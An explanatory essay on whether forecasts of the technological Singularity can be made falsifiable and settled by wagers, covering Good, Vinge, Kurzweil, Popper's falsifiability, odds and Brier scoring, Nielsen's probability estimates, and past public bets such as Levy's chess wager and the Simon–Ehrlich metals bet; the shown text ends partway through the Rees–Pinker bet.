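# Can the Singularity Be Bet On? Falsifiable Forecasts, Win Conditions and the Record of Public Wagers

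## What is being forecast, and what makes a forecast falsifiable and bettable?

The technological Singularity is a predicted break in history caused by machine intelligence or runaway technical progress. The idea goes back to the 1960s, and its advocates have proposed dates for it, some already past and some decades away. Critics object that the forecast is too vague for any event to refute it. People on both sides have responded by betting money on versions of it, from a 2002 wager on the Turing test (which asks whether a machine can pass for a human in conversation) to an August 2026 wager on economic growth. How much these wagers can settle depends on exactly what the forecasters expect and on what a forecast must contain before anyone can lose money on it.

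### The first statements and their dates

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the earliest full version of the forecast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he argued that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as any machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* treats this definition as the origin of the idea. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. In *The Social Implications of Artificial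 Intelligence* (1962), he had guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". He also wrote there of an "explosive" development in science, and explained in a note that he meant a pace far faster than any science had ever seen.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its present name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) argued that the creation of greater-than-human intelligence would trigger the Singularity, and he described four ways such an intelligence might arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human intellect. He did not count fast technical progress without such an intelligence as a Singularity, because it would bring only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In the abstract, he predicted that the means to create superhuman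 intelligence would exist within thirty years, or by 2023. He was more careful in the body of the paper, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave these dates to avoid "relative-time ambiguity", since the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years.

So the same short paper supports two verdicts. The *Vernor Vinge* entry in Boys Who Cried AI, an online archive of failed AI predictions, marks the forecast as closed and incorrect because the thirty years ran out in 2023. But the forecast stays open until the end of 2030 under the window that Vinge himself set.

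The best-known date for the Singularity is 2045, which the American inventor Ray Kurzweil set in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, describes the Singularity as a "future period" in which technical change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil expected machines to match human intelligence by the end of the 2020s, but he considered this only a precursor. He also stated that growth rates will remain finite throughout, though they will look vertical to people with unenhanced brains.

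Kurzweil based the 2045 date on arithmetic about hardware, which AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs. He estimated the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expected that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second and the world would spend a trillion dollars a year on computing. That is 10⁹ times a thousand dollars, so one year's new hardware would provide 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, matching all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, a thousand dollars would buy 10²⁶, and one year's hardware would have a billion times the capacity of all those brains. Kurzweil judged the first milestone too small to be the Singularity and the second big enough. AI Impacts objects that it is unclear why a break in history should come at a billion and not sooner. Anyone can check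 how much computing a thousand dollars buys, but the hardware trend does not show that a given amount of computing would cause such a break.

### Three claims under one name

Good, Vinge and Kurzweil were forecasting different things. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted ideas about the Singularity into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a strong one.

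The first school is accelerating change, whose main advocate is Kurzweil. It holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so people who extrapolate from their own lifetimes expect too little change. In its strong form, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, and forecasters can use them to predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. The second school, Vinge's event horizon, holds that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. In its strong form, nobody can predict anything about that future, because predicting a smarter mind's choices would take an equally smart mind. The third school, the intelligence explosion of Good and Yudkowsky, holds that improved minds will make further improvements to minds.

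Yudkowsky quantified the strong form of the third claim by requiring each improvement in intelligence to trigger, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement triggers an average of 0.9 others, the first leads to a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 improvements, counting itself, and then the chain dies out. If the average is above 1, the sum grows without bound, and the process continues until it reaches physical limits.

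The three core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending the historical curve of computer hardware past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This forecast contradicts the event horizon, under which no such description is possible, and the intelligence explosion, under which progress would by then be far above the old curve. The conflict affects how bets are settled. Suppose that AI passes human level and hardware keeps improving at exactly its old rate. Someone who bet on smooth curves should win and someone who bet on an explosion should lose, but two people who had bet only on "the Singularity" would disagree about who had won.

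The third version can be divided further. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a software explosion, in which better AI programs are enough to keep progress accelerating, a second type that also needs AI-driven advances in chip technology, and a "full-stack" explosion that needs AI-driven chip production as well. New chip factories take years to build, longer than new training runs take, so the three could happen at quite different times.

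### Why an undated forecast cannot lose

The philosopher of science Karl Popper held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out some possible observation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses "unicorns exist" to show that a bare claim of existence fails this test. Finding a unicorn would prove the claim, but no number of failed searches could disprove it, because there might be a unicorn somewhere else.

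An undated forecast has the same form, but it concerns time instead of space. "Someone will build an ultraintelligent machine" would be confirmed if the machine appeared, but no amount of waiting can refute it. The sceptic's reply, "nobody ever will", could be refuted by a single machine but never established by waiting, so by Popper's standard it is the more scientific position. It is also the worse side of a bet with no deadline, because the believer may win some day and the sceptic never can. A deadline fixes this by setting a finite period to check. If Good had bet that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by the end of the twentieth century, his opponent could have collected on 1 January 2001.

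A date alone does not make a forecast falsifiable. Popper complained that the theories of the psychoanalysts Freud and Adler fitted whatever anyone did. They could explain a man drowning a child as repression and a man diving in to save the child as sublimation. "The Singularity will arrive by 2045" has the same defect unless someone defines what counts as its arrival. In 2046 a believer and a sceptic could look at the same machines and disagree about whether they showed a profound transformation or ordinary progress.

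Vinge did better than most here, since he tried to describe what we would see if the Singularity were not coming. If brains turned out to compute far more than most researchers supposed, or if machine minds were impossible in principle, he expected hardware performance to level off in the early 2000s, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex design work. Powerful machines would exist, but nothing would "wake up". He also listed signs that the Singularity was approaching, such as automation moving into higher and higher levels of work. All of these signs are observable, but he attached no figures to them, so people could still dispute whether performance had levelled off.

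A missed date does not oblige anyone to give up the underlying theory, because a prediction always depends on other assumptions, any of which may be at fault. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper accepted changing those assumptions to save a theory if the change led to new predictions that could also fail. When Uranus strayed from its calculated orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws, supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it, worked out where that planet had to be, and found Neptune in 1846. Popper contrasted this with Marxists who blamed counter-revolutionaries for the survival of capitalism and predicted nothing new. A Singularity forecaster whose year has passed may point to slow chips or cautious governments, and the excuse is worth considering if the forecaster also gives a new year and a new condition.

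Popper thought untestable ideas could be meaningful and could later become testable. Copernicus's sun-centred system at first yielded no prediction that could have refuted it, but later astronomers found some. The idea of the Singularity could become testable in the same way, though Popper also argued separately that the growth of knowledge cannot be predicted.

### What a bet adds

A falsifiable forecast needs an observable condition and a deadline. In a bet, the parties write these down as the win condition. They also need an adjudicator, which may be a person, a panel or a published statistic, to determine the resolution (which side has won). Finally, they need stakes and payout terms that fix who pays whom, on what day and in what form.

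The adjudicator addresses a problem that Popper saw in science generally. An observation that seems to refute a theory may itself be mistaken. Researchers can test for the mistake, but a critic can dispute that test in the same way, and so on indefinitely. Scientists can leave such a dispute open for decades, but bettors need to settle the bet, so they agree in advance whose ruling will be final, even if it turns out to be a poor one. The stakes give each party a reason to read the wording closely before signing. They also discourage reinterpreting a forecast afterwards, because the loser has to pay even if they still defend the theory.

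Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, use a "clarity test" to check how a question is worded. Howard (1988) wrote in *Decision Analysis* that the test makes sure "we know what we are talking about". The wording passes if a clairvoyant could tell whether the event happened without first asking what the question means. This imaginary clairvoyant has every future newspaper and instrument reading but exercises no judgement.

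Vinge's "greater than human intelligence" fails the clairvoyant test because the clairvoyant would have to ask which tasks and which human it refers to. Good's definition does somewhat better because it covers all intellectual activities and any person, so one intellectual task at which one person still keeps up with the machine is enough to show that the machine is not ultraintelligent. The clairvoyant would still need to know which activities are intellectual and how far ahead a machine must be to "far surpass" someone.

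*$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can’t Ask the Right Questions*, by the forecasting company Good Judgment, criticises questions that AI chatbots had drafted about a war. Some lacked clear metrics, and others would have resolved only long after the fighting had ended, too late to help a policymaker. Both faults are hard to avoid in long-range forecasts. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) notes that forecasting tournaments on threats to humanity's survival suffer from slow feedback and "elusive proxies". A proxy is a measurable event used in place of the one people disagree about. Singularity bets nearly always need a proxy, and the events that are easiest to measure tend to be the least relevant to the disagreement.

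### What the odds reveal

The stakes also carry information about belief. Suppose that a believer puts up 250 dollars against a sceptic's 750 on some event. If the believer thinks the event has probability *p*, the expected gain is 750*p* − 250(1 − *p*) dollars. This is zero when *p* is 0.25. In general the implied probability, the chance at which a side breaks even, is:

own stake ÷ (own stake + other side's stake) = 250 ÷ (250 + 750) = 25%

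For the sceptic the same sum gives 75% that the event will not happen.

Agreeing to this bet shows only that the believer puts the chance at 25% or more and the sceptic puts it at 25% or less. A believer at 60% and a sceptic at 5% would both accept, with expected gains of $350 and $200. So would a pair at 26% and 24%, who hardly disagree. To find out what probability someone actually assigns, one has to see which odds they refuse. Even the 25% bounds assume that both parties are betting to make money. People also bet for publicity or to show that they mean what they say, and either motive can lead them to accept odds worse than their beliefs would justify.

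The result is also weak evidence. Suppose an observer finds two rival theories equally credible, and one gives the event a 60% chance while the other gives it 25%. If the event happens, the observer's confidence in the first theory should rise to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.25), or about 71%. If it does not happen, that confidence should fall to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.75), or about 35%. Neither outcome rules out either theory. Similarly, one failure does not refute Good's "more probable than not", because a person who is right 60% of the time should expect to be wrong in four forecasts out of ten. Testing a probability properly requires many forecasts from the same person, so that one can count how often the events given 60% occurred, and nobody can make a hundred independent forecasts of the Singularity.

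### From a slogan to a wager

The difference between a slogan and a contract is easiest to see by turning one into the other step by step, starting with "The Singularity is near", which no observation can contradict.

1. *AI systems will soon improve AI systems in a loop that speeds itself up.* The speaker has now chosen the intelligence explosion. Kurzweil's merger of people with machines has dropped out, and so has Vinge's horizon. Whether a software-only loop counts is still open.

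2. *This will happen by the end of 2045.* Now the sceptic can win. But someone who is right about the loop and wrong by a single year loses as completely as someone who was wrong about everything.

3. *By the end of 2045, gross world product will have grown by at least 30% in a single calendar year.* Gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, and here it is a proxy. The clairvoyant no longer has to ask what a self-accelerating loop is. The cost is that such a loop might run for years inside a few laboratories while regulation or a shortage of factories held the economy back, and the believer would lose. Growth could also leap for a dull reason, such as recovery from a disaster, and the believer would win undeservedly.

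4. *The World Bank's first published figure for real growth will decide.* This settles whose number counts and shuts out later revisions. It also shuts out any gain that the statisticians fail to measure, free services for example, and it assumes that the World Bank will still be publishing in 2046. Careful parties would name a substitute.

5. *If that figure is 30% or more for any calendar year from 2027 to 2045, the sceptic pays the believer 750 dollars; if not, the believer pays the sceptic 250 dollars, in either case by 31 December 2046.* Two strangers could sign this, and a third could enforce it. It makes no provision for what 750 dollars would be worth to anybody in a world whose output had just grown by 30% in a year.

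## Does the idea of a Singularity rule out its own test?

Two people could bet on gross world product, but some critics think no wording can make a Singularity testable. If the Singularity is the point past which nobody can predict anything, it is hard to see how a prediction about it could fail. Other critics hold that nobody can forecast the growth of knowledge, that the whole dispute is philosophical, or that a probability given to a single event can never turn out wrong.

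### Knowing the outcome without the moves

Vinge wrote in 1993 that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, notes for a public talk, Vinge (2007) wrote that events beyond the Singularity are as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm". If that is literally true, nothing that happens after the Singularity can count against the forecast. Great wealth, general ruin and a world much like today's would all be compatible with it, because the forecaster never said what to expect.

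But people often know where a process will end without knowing its steps. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the forum LessWrong, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play equally well by making them. Its programmers could not make such predictions, yet they knew it would steer towards a win.

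The article compares Deep Blue with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. Before each move, you assign a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. You therefore make the same forecast of the next move for both programs, but very different forecasts of who will win. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought poor, its search has probably found something you missed and you are in more trouble than you realised, whereas if RandomBlue makes that move, it has probably blundered.

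A forecaster can have firm expectations about the result of a superhuman machine's actions without knowing what those actions will be. This is easier in chess, where the goal is fixed and the result is clear, but nobody knows what goal a machine smarter than any person would have. The article argues that some signs of intelligence do not depend on the goal. If we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could infer that it moved energy efficiently and that something intelligent had designed it, without knowing what the energy was for. Bettors could likewise choose a condition that many different goals would bring about, such as a huge rise in the energy that machines capture.

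Bettors can also place the win condition before the horizon. Vinge expected symptoms as the Singularity approached, including the spread of automation and a shortening of the time radical ideas take to become commonplace. He estimated that this took decades when he began writing and about eighteen months by 1993, though he admitted that he might just be losing his imagination with age. But he also thought that the final step might surprise even the researchers responsible, and that the post-human era might follow within a month or two, or even a day or two. An adjudicator who needs a full year of economic statistics would be too late in that case, but would have plenty of time in a slower Singularity.

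The claim that events after the Singularity are unpredictable can be tested. Suppose forecasters publish detailed predictions for the years up to 2050, and superhuman machines arrive in 2040. If the predictions are as accurate for the years after 2040 as for the years before, that would be strong evidence against the event horizon, though not against the intelligence explosion.

### Popper on knowledge, laws and trends

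Popper's objection covers far more than machines. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) he attacked the belief that history follows laws towards a fixed end. He had worked out the main arguments by 1935 but thought that they showed only that historicism was a poor method. By 1957 he believed he had a strict refutation, which naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out in outline:

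1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of human history.

Popper supported the second premise by arguing that no scientific predictor, human or otherwise, can predict its own future results. Someone who could state today what physicists will discover in 2040 would already have made the discovery.

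This argument is convincing about the content of future knowledge, but a bettor needs to predict much less than that. A forecaster can estimate quite well how many inventions people will patent next year without being able to describe them. Popper accepted predictions that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and he ruled out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge affects it. The Singularity is close to the worst case by that standard, because new knowledge would drive nearly all of it. Its forecasters also have no record of earlier Singularities to work from, whereas patent forecasters have a long record of past patents.

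Philosophers disagree about whether the proof works. An article in Mises Wire argues that it fails, and that even a sound version would leave some things about the future knowable. Lagerspetz (2004), in *Predictability and the growth of knowledge*, defends the proof against some critics but concludes that it itself rests on a weak form of historicism. The first premise seems the likely source, because it generalises about history and assumes that knowledge will continue to matter as it has so far.

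Popper also distinguished conditional predictions from prophecies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that natural science typically yields statements like "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Astronomers can turn these into dated prophecies of eclipses only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive, and modern society has none of these properties. Good's claim that an intelligence explosion will follow if people build an ultraintelligent machine is a conditional prediction, but the date he gave for the machine was a prophecy. Bettors can test the conditional alone by agreeing to return the stakes if nobody builds the machine.

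Most dates for the Singularity come from trends, and Popper denied that a trend can support a prediction as a law can. A law is universal, while a trend describes one stretch of history and may stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. He named technical progress as one of the trends that people mistake for laws. Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", which he extends from microchips back to the Big Bang, seems to be one such trend. Sceptics have relied on trends too. In 2005 Theodore Modis, a prominent critic of Kurzweil, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and expected adoption to level off at around 72%. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, put internet use in the United States at about 92% and still rising, though they add that Modis offered his figure only as a rough notion.

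Popper also worried about predicting unique events. Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, quotes his remark that even the most careful observation of one caterpillar will not help us predict the butterfly. People who have seen other caterpillars can predict it, but we have only one human history to observe.

These arguments do not rule out every dated forecast. *Predictions* (2009), an essay on social science, makes roughly the right distinction. It defends forecasts of limited outcomes that give a range of possibilities with probabilities and rest on known causes, but rejects forecasts of the total state of a society. A 10% chance of 30% world growth in some year before 2046 could therefore qualify if the forecaster can say what would cause it, while a description of life in 2099 does not. The essay also warns that unrecognised causes may intervene, a good reason to distrust probabilities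 very close to 0 or 100%.

### Is the disagreement philosophical?

Fisher and Severini, two political scientists at Georgetown University, argue that people who disagree about whether AI will transform society disagree mostly about history and technological change, and much less about the technology itself. They say any position has to answer three questions, and they think none of the answers can be proved scientifically. Is a non-biological intelligence possible, and could we recognise one? How far ahead can anyone sensibly predict? Will technical progress speed up, hold steady or stagnate?

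A bet can avoid the question of whether a machine is intelligent by specifying what the machine must do. The philosopher John Searle denied that a machine could be intelligent in the way that living things are. One of his followers could lose a bet about a machine's performance, pay up, and still deny that the machine was intelligent, because the bet would settle only what the machine did.

We can learn how far ahead people can predict by checking whether old twenty-year forecasts did better than guesses. Fisher and Severini themselves cite evidence about the path of progress. They describe a contest between innovations and the bottlenecks that hold innovation back, and they cite a 2020 economics paper on whether ideas are getting harder to find, which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, keeping the flow of discoveries constant would take twice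 the research effort after 13 years and four times the effort after 26. If AI reversed the decline, economists could measure the change. This evidence isn't proof, but bettors only need evidence that could change the odds.

Fisher and Severini are more persuasive about the people involved. They divide both believers and sceptics into strong and weak camps. Strong believers think the transformation is inevitable, and weak believers think it is likely. Weak sceptics dispute the rates and the models, while strong sceptics doubt that long-range forecasts of technology mean anything. Strong sceptics therefore can't offer odds, and strong believers who give no date can't agree to the terms of a bet. That leaves weak believers and weak sceptics to bet with one another, and they already agree about most of the method.

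The two authors also distrust the probabilities that weak believers use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) took its dates for human-level AI from surveys of experts. In the more recent survey, only 31% of the people approached replied, and about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters organised. People who already took the idea seriously were probably more likely to answer.

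Unlike forecasts of eclipses, forecasts of AI can also affect the outcome. Fisher and Severini point out that governments and companies that believe AGI is inevitable will race to build it first. A believer who won a bet because of such a race would deserve the money, but the win would be poor evidence that technology advances under its own momentum.

### Scoring a 70% forecast

A 70% chance of a Singularity by 2045 is no easier to refute than Good's "more probable than not". Weather forecasters have the same problem and deal with it by scoring large numbers of forecasts. A common measure is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

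This rule makes honesty the best policy. If you believe 70% but announce a probability *q*, your expected score is:

0.7(1 − *q*)² + 0.3*q*²

The lowest value is 0.21, at *q* = 0.7. If you announce 100% to sound bold, your expected score worsens to 0.30.

Overconfidence shows up clearly over many forecasts. Nielsen, in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, describes a 1960 experiment in which people who were 100% certain they could spell a word were right only 80% of the time. Their average Brier score on those words would be 0.20, and saying 80% would have improved it to 0.16. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which outcomes are likelier. *Vingean uncertainty* notes that if Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, a person who gives each one a 5% chance is certain to be well calibrated, meaning that events given 5% happen 5% of the time. Someone who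 could pick out the likelier moves would get a better Brier score.

If a forecaster gives each of 100 independent events a 70% chance, about 70 should happen, give or take about five, and a count of 50 would discredit the forecaster. With ten events, a count of five would be unremarkable, and the Singularity is only one event. The Brier score can still rank two people on a single event, but it favours whoever gave the higher probability to what happened. If the Singularity comes by 2045, a fanatic who said 100% scores a perfect 0 and beats the careful forecaster who said 70%.

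Forecasters can give critics more to check by making many short-range forecasts about chips, research and growth, though skill at these may not carry over to an event without precedent. They can also say how their probability is spread over time. Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster gives a 70% chance of a Singularity in the 19 years to the end of 2045, and assumes the chance is the same each year until it happens. The yearly chance is then about 6.1%, because 0.939¹⁹ is about 0.30. After ten years without a Singularity, the chance for the remaining nine is 1 − 0.939⁹, or about 43%. If the forecaster still says 70% in 2037, critics can fairly ask what has changed. A forecaster who expects most of the chance to fall in the 2040s can answer that question in advance by saying so in 2027.

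### Nielsen's three steps

The physicist Michael Nielsen tried to work out which probabilities a reasonable person could hold. He split Vinge's forecast into three events and gave the whole sequence a hundred years:

- A: people build computers of at least human intelligence.
- B: those computers rapidly and repeatedly increase their own intelligence.
- C: this transforms the world so much that a "post-human era" begins.

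If C cannot happen without B, and B cannot happen without A, then:

p(C) = p(A) × p(B given A) × p(C given B)

Nielsen argued for ranges rather than exact values. He thought that putting A at 1% would mean claiming a deep insight into how human thought works that nobody yet has, and that putting it at 99% would be just as overconfident, because it would assume that no obstacle lay ahead.

| | p(A) | p(B given A) | p(C given B) | p(C) |
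|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest reasonable | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.002 |
| Lowest moderate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.012 |
| Highest moderate | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.512 |
| Highest reasonable | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.729 |

Even the most reluctant reasonable person therefore ends up at one chance in 500, and a moderate one somewhere between about 1% and 50%.

One commenter found a weakness in Nielsen's formula, which is that another step can be inserted between B and C, for instance that the machines take any interest in the physical world. Nielsen replied that nothing changes, because p(C given B) is the product of the two smaller steps' probabilities. That is correct for exact probabilities, but if each smaller step gets the same cautious range of 0.2 to 0.9, the product runs from 0.04 to 0.81, and the lowest value for p(C) falls from 0.2% to 0.04%. A sceptic could make it as low as they liked by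 adding steps. The formula also leaves out any Singularity that does not come through self-improving computers, such as one reached by Vinge's biological route. Another commenter objected that a literally "utterly unrecognizable" world was very unlikely, since the continents would still be there, and Nielsen agreed that the phrase was too vague.

The split is more useful for planning tests than for estimating probabilities. Sceptics have to say which step they doubt, and people can bet on each step separately. If A happens, p(A) becomes 1, and the lowest moderate estimate for C rises from 1.2% to 6%. If A happens and B does not follow, believers in an intelligence explosion will have made a specific prediction that failed, provided they defined "rapidly" beforehand.

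### Vinge's signs of failure

Unlike Nielsen's numbers, Vinge's 2007 talk describes a world in which the Singularity fails to arrive. He called it "the Age of Failed Dreams". In this scenario, people never work out how to write the necessary software. Creating software remains a job for software engineers, and projects that try to exploit more powerful hardware fail more and more spectacularly, some so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Large attempts at total automation go wrong too. Vinge imagined a bug in a fully automatic system that brings a dozen aircraft to the same point in the sky. Customers stop demanding faster chips that nobody can use properly, so manufacturers slow down. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. Data storage and other simple, regular structures are the last to stagnate.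 People end up with superb entertainment and enormous databases that they lack the software to exploit.

The 2007 version is a better test than the levelling-off of hardware that Vinge described in 1993, because it gives a cause and an order of events: software fails first, then demand falls, then hardware stalls. If chips stopped improving because of physical limits while software flourished, that would not be the Age of Failed Dreams. In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge (2005) had already contrasted a future in which hardware and software settle into an equilibrium with a Singularity that needs exponential hardware growth to continue for long enough.

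Vinge's list still has no figures. Large software projects fail in every decade, and good entertainment would be unsurprising with or without a Singularity. The list's closest thing to a deadline is a joke about nerds in old people's homes in 2040 asking where the Singularity is. Vinge still regarded the Singularity as the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so a nuclear war would not have counted against him. A sceptic who wanted to bet on the list would have to add numbers. The sceptic might bet, for example, that the price of a given amount of computing will fall by less than half between 2030 and 2040, that engineers will still know how to make better chips, and that no major war will have intervened.

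## What do older public bets on technology and progress show?

In 1968 a sceptic about machine chess bet against several AI researchers, and they agreed on a deadline and a condition that any chess player could check. In 1980 an economist and a biologist bet on the price of metals, and in 2017 an astronomer and a psychologist bet on a biological disaster. The deadlines of all these bets have passed, so we can see what their terms left out, although none of them concerned the Singularity.

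### David Levy and the chess programs

In August 1968, David Levy, the reigning Scottish chess champion, beat John McCarthy, a Stanford professor and pioneer of AI, in a friendly game at a party in Edinburgh. According to *The Levy Bet* (Levy and Newborn, 1982), McCarthy then said that a computer program would beat Levy within ten years, and Levy offered to bet £500 that he was wrong. Their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took half of McCarthy's side of the bet.

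In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalled that he was earning £895 a year at the time. Seymour Papert of MIT later offered to bet on five years, but Levy refused because he thought the term unfair to Papert, who then joined the bet for £250. Ed Kozdrowicki, who had worked on a chess program, added another £250. Around 1974 Michie raised his own share by £250, bringing the total to £1,250, and made a side bet that any program that beat Levy would be one Michie had helped to develop.

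The rules of chess settle who has won a game, but Levy's bet was made on a handshake with no written terms, which left some room for argument over what counted as beating him. A program from Northwestern University had already beaten him at blitz, a very fast form of chess. Its successor, Chess 4.7, won one game of the 1978 match in Toronto that decided the bet. The Chess Programming Wiki describes the condition as defeat in a tournament match, and on that reading neither loss would have lost Levy the bet.

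He prepared for the match by studying how the programs worked. They searched a few moves ahead and did not plan further, so he checked each position for short tactical traps and otherwise made quiet moves that would matter only much later. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, then won the next two. In the fourth he tried a sharp, risky opening and lost. He returned to slow play in the fifth and won the match 3½–1½, with the sixth game unplayed.

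Levy thought the program was at least 200 rating points weaker than he was. Under the usual rating formula, a player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76%. Levy scored 70%, which corresponds to an advantage of about 150 points. The bet recorded only that he had won. A series of ratings would also have shown how quickly the programs were catching up.

McCarthy, Michie and Papert paid, but Kozdrowicki never did. McCarthy wrote to Levy that he did not mind losing. He had expected an intelligent program to beat Levy, but the best programs had improved by brute force, examining huge numbers of positions. So even in this bet, chess strength was a proxy for intelligence. If Chess 4.7 had won the match, McCarthy would have collected the money without seeing the kind of machine he had predicted.

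In 1979 Levy bet the computer scientist Dan McCracken $1,000 that no computer would beat him in a chess match for another five years. He won that bet in 1984 by beating Cray Blitz, the world computer chess champion, 4–0. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the program lost two of the games because of hardware failures, though one of its programmers doubted that it could have won the match even without them. By then Levy could see serious progress and wanted no more bets. He offered $1,000 to the first team whose program beat him in a match, and *Omni* magazine added $4,000. Deep Thought, developed at Carnegie Mellon University, won the prize in December 1989 by beating him 4–0, the score he had predicted.

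Levy won his bet in 1978 but misjudged where computer chess was heading. In 1973 he had written that he would still win if the period were extended by ten years, and he was right. No program beat him in a match until 1989, so McCarthy's forecast came true after 21 years instead of ten. But Levy had also speculated that no program would earn the title of International Master, which he held, before the end of the century, and that an electronic world champion belonged in science fiction. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, which shows that Levy's win was very poor evidence that machines would never master chess.

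Levy also did worse when he set no deadline. In an interview quoted by the Chess Programming Wiki, Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, recalled Levy telling him in the mid-1970s that computers would never play the ending of rook and pawn against rook. Thompson worked out that evening that a computer could solve the ending completely by storing the right move for every position in a table. He then spent about ten years on such tables.

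### Simon, Ehrlich and five metals

The biologist Paul Ehrlich argued in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that a growing population would run short of food and resources. The economist Julian Simon expected people to respond to shortages by finding new supplies and substitutes. He publicly offered to stake $10,000 that the cost of raw materials would not rise "in the long run", and let his opponent choose the materials and any date more than a year away. Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and a ten-year period from 29 September 1980.

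They settled on a smaller sum, $1,000, and on paper bought $200 worth of each of five metals at 1980 prices. If the basket cost more in 1990, after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay. Copper, for example, fell by about 24%, which added $48 (24% of $200) to Ehrlich's loss, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). All five prices fell, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

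Unlike in Levy's bet, the payout in this one grew with the size of the error. Ehrlich's side could lose at most $1,000, and only if the metals became free, while Simon's possible loss had no limit. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) therefore treats the bet as a short sale, in which Simon profited if Ehrlich's portfolio lost value.

The world's population grew by more than 800 million during those ten years, so the pressure Ehrlich feared did arrive, but prices still fell, which is some evidence for Simon. To find out how much, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, reran the bet from every starting year between 1900 and 1998. Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of the 99 ten-year periods, with an average gain of 12.8%, and 59.5% of the 84 periods of 25 years. The actual decade, 1980 to 1990, was one of the 15 worst for him, and the best was 1998 to 2008.

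These percentages are less reliable than they look because the ten-year periods overlap. The period from 1980 to 1990 shares nine of its ten years with the period from 1981 to 1991, and 109 years of prices contain only ten separate decades. With so few independent trials, 61.6% is hard to distinguish from an even chance. Hannah Ritchie, who wrote the analysis for Our World in Data, compared prices metal by metal and decade by decade and found a roughly even split. Emmett and Grabowski think Ehrlich could have done better than even by using what people knew in 1980 to choose his metals and amounts more carefully.

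Ritchie still agrees more with Simon. The world now mines about 40 times as much copper and 250 times as much nickel as in 1900, yet the real prices of the five metals are not much different. This supports Simon's original claim that costs would not rise in the long run. But in the bet he predicted that prices would fall within ten years, which his theory did not imply. If a price has no long-term trend, whether it is higher or lower a decade later depends largely on recessions, wars and cartels, so a bettor who correctly believes there is no trend has no advantage. Short-term bets on economic growth or chip prices carry the same risk.

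### Rees, Pinker and the origin of Covid-19

In 2002 the British astronomer Martin Rees staked $1,000 on a prediction much harder to check than metal prices, which are published. By 2020, he wrote, "an instance of bioerror or bioterror will have killed a million people". Bioterror is a deliberate biological attack, and bioerror is an accident with similar effects. Hennessy's *Sir Martin Rees and His Thousand-Dollar Bet* quotes the prediction from Rees's book *Our Final Hour*.

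The psychologist Steven Pinker took the other side in 2017 on the website Long Bets, with a total of $400 at stake. The wording, which UnHerd quotes, now required "one million casualties in a single event within a six-month period" that started no later than 31 December 2020. This made it easier for Rees to win, since casualties can include people who fall ill and survive, and the six months could run into 2021.

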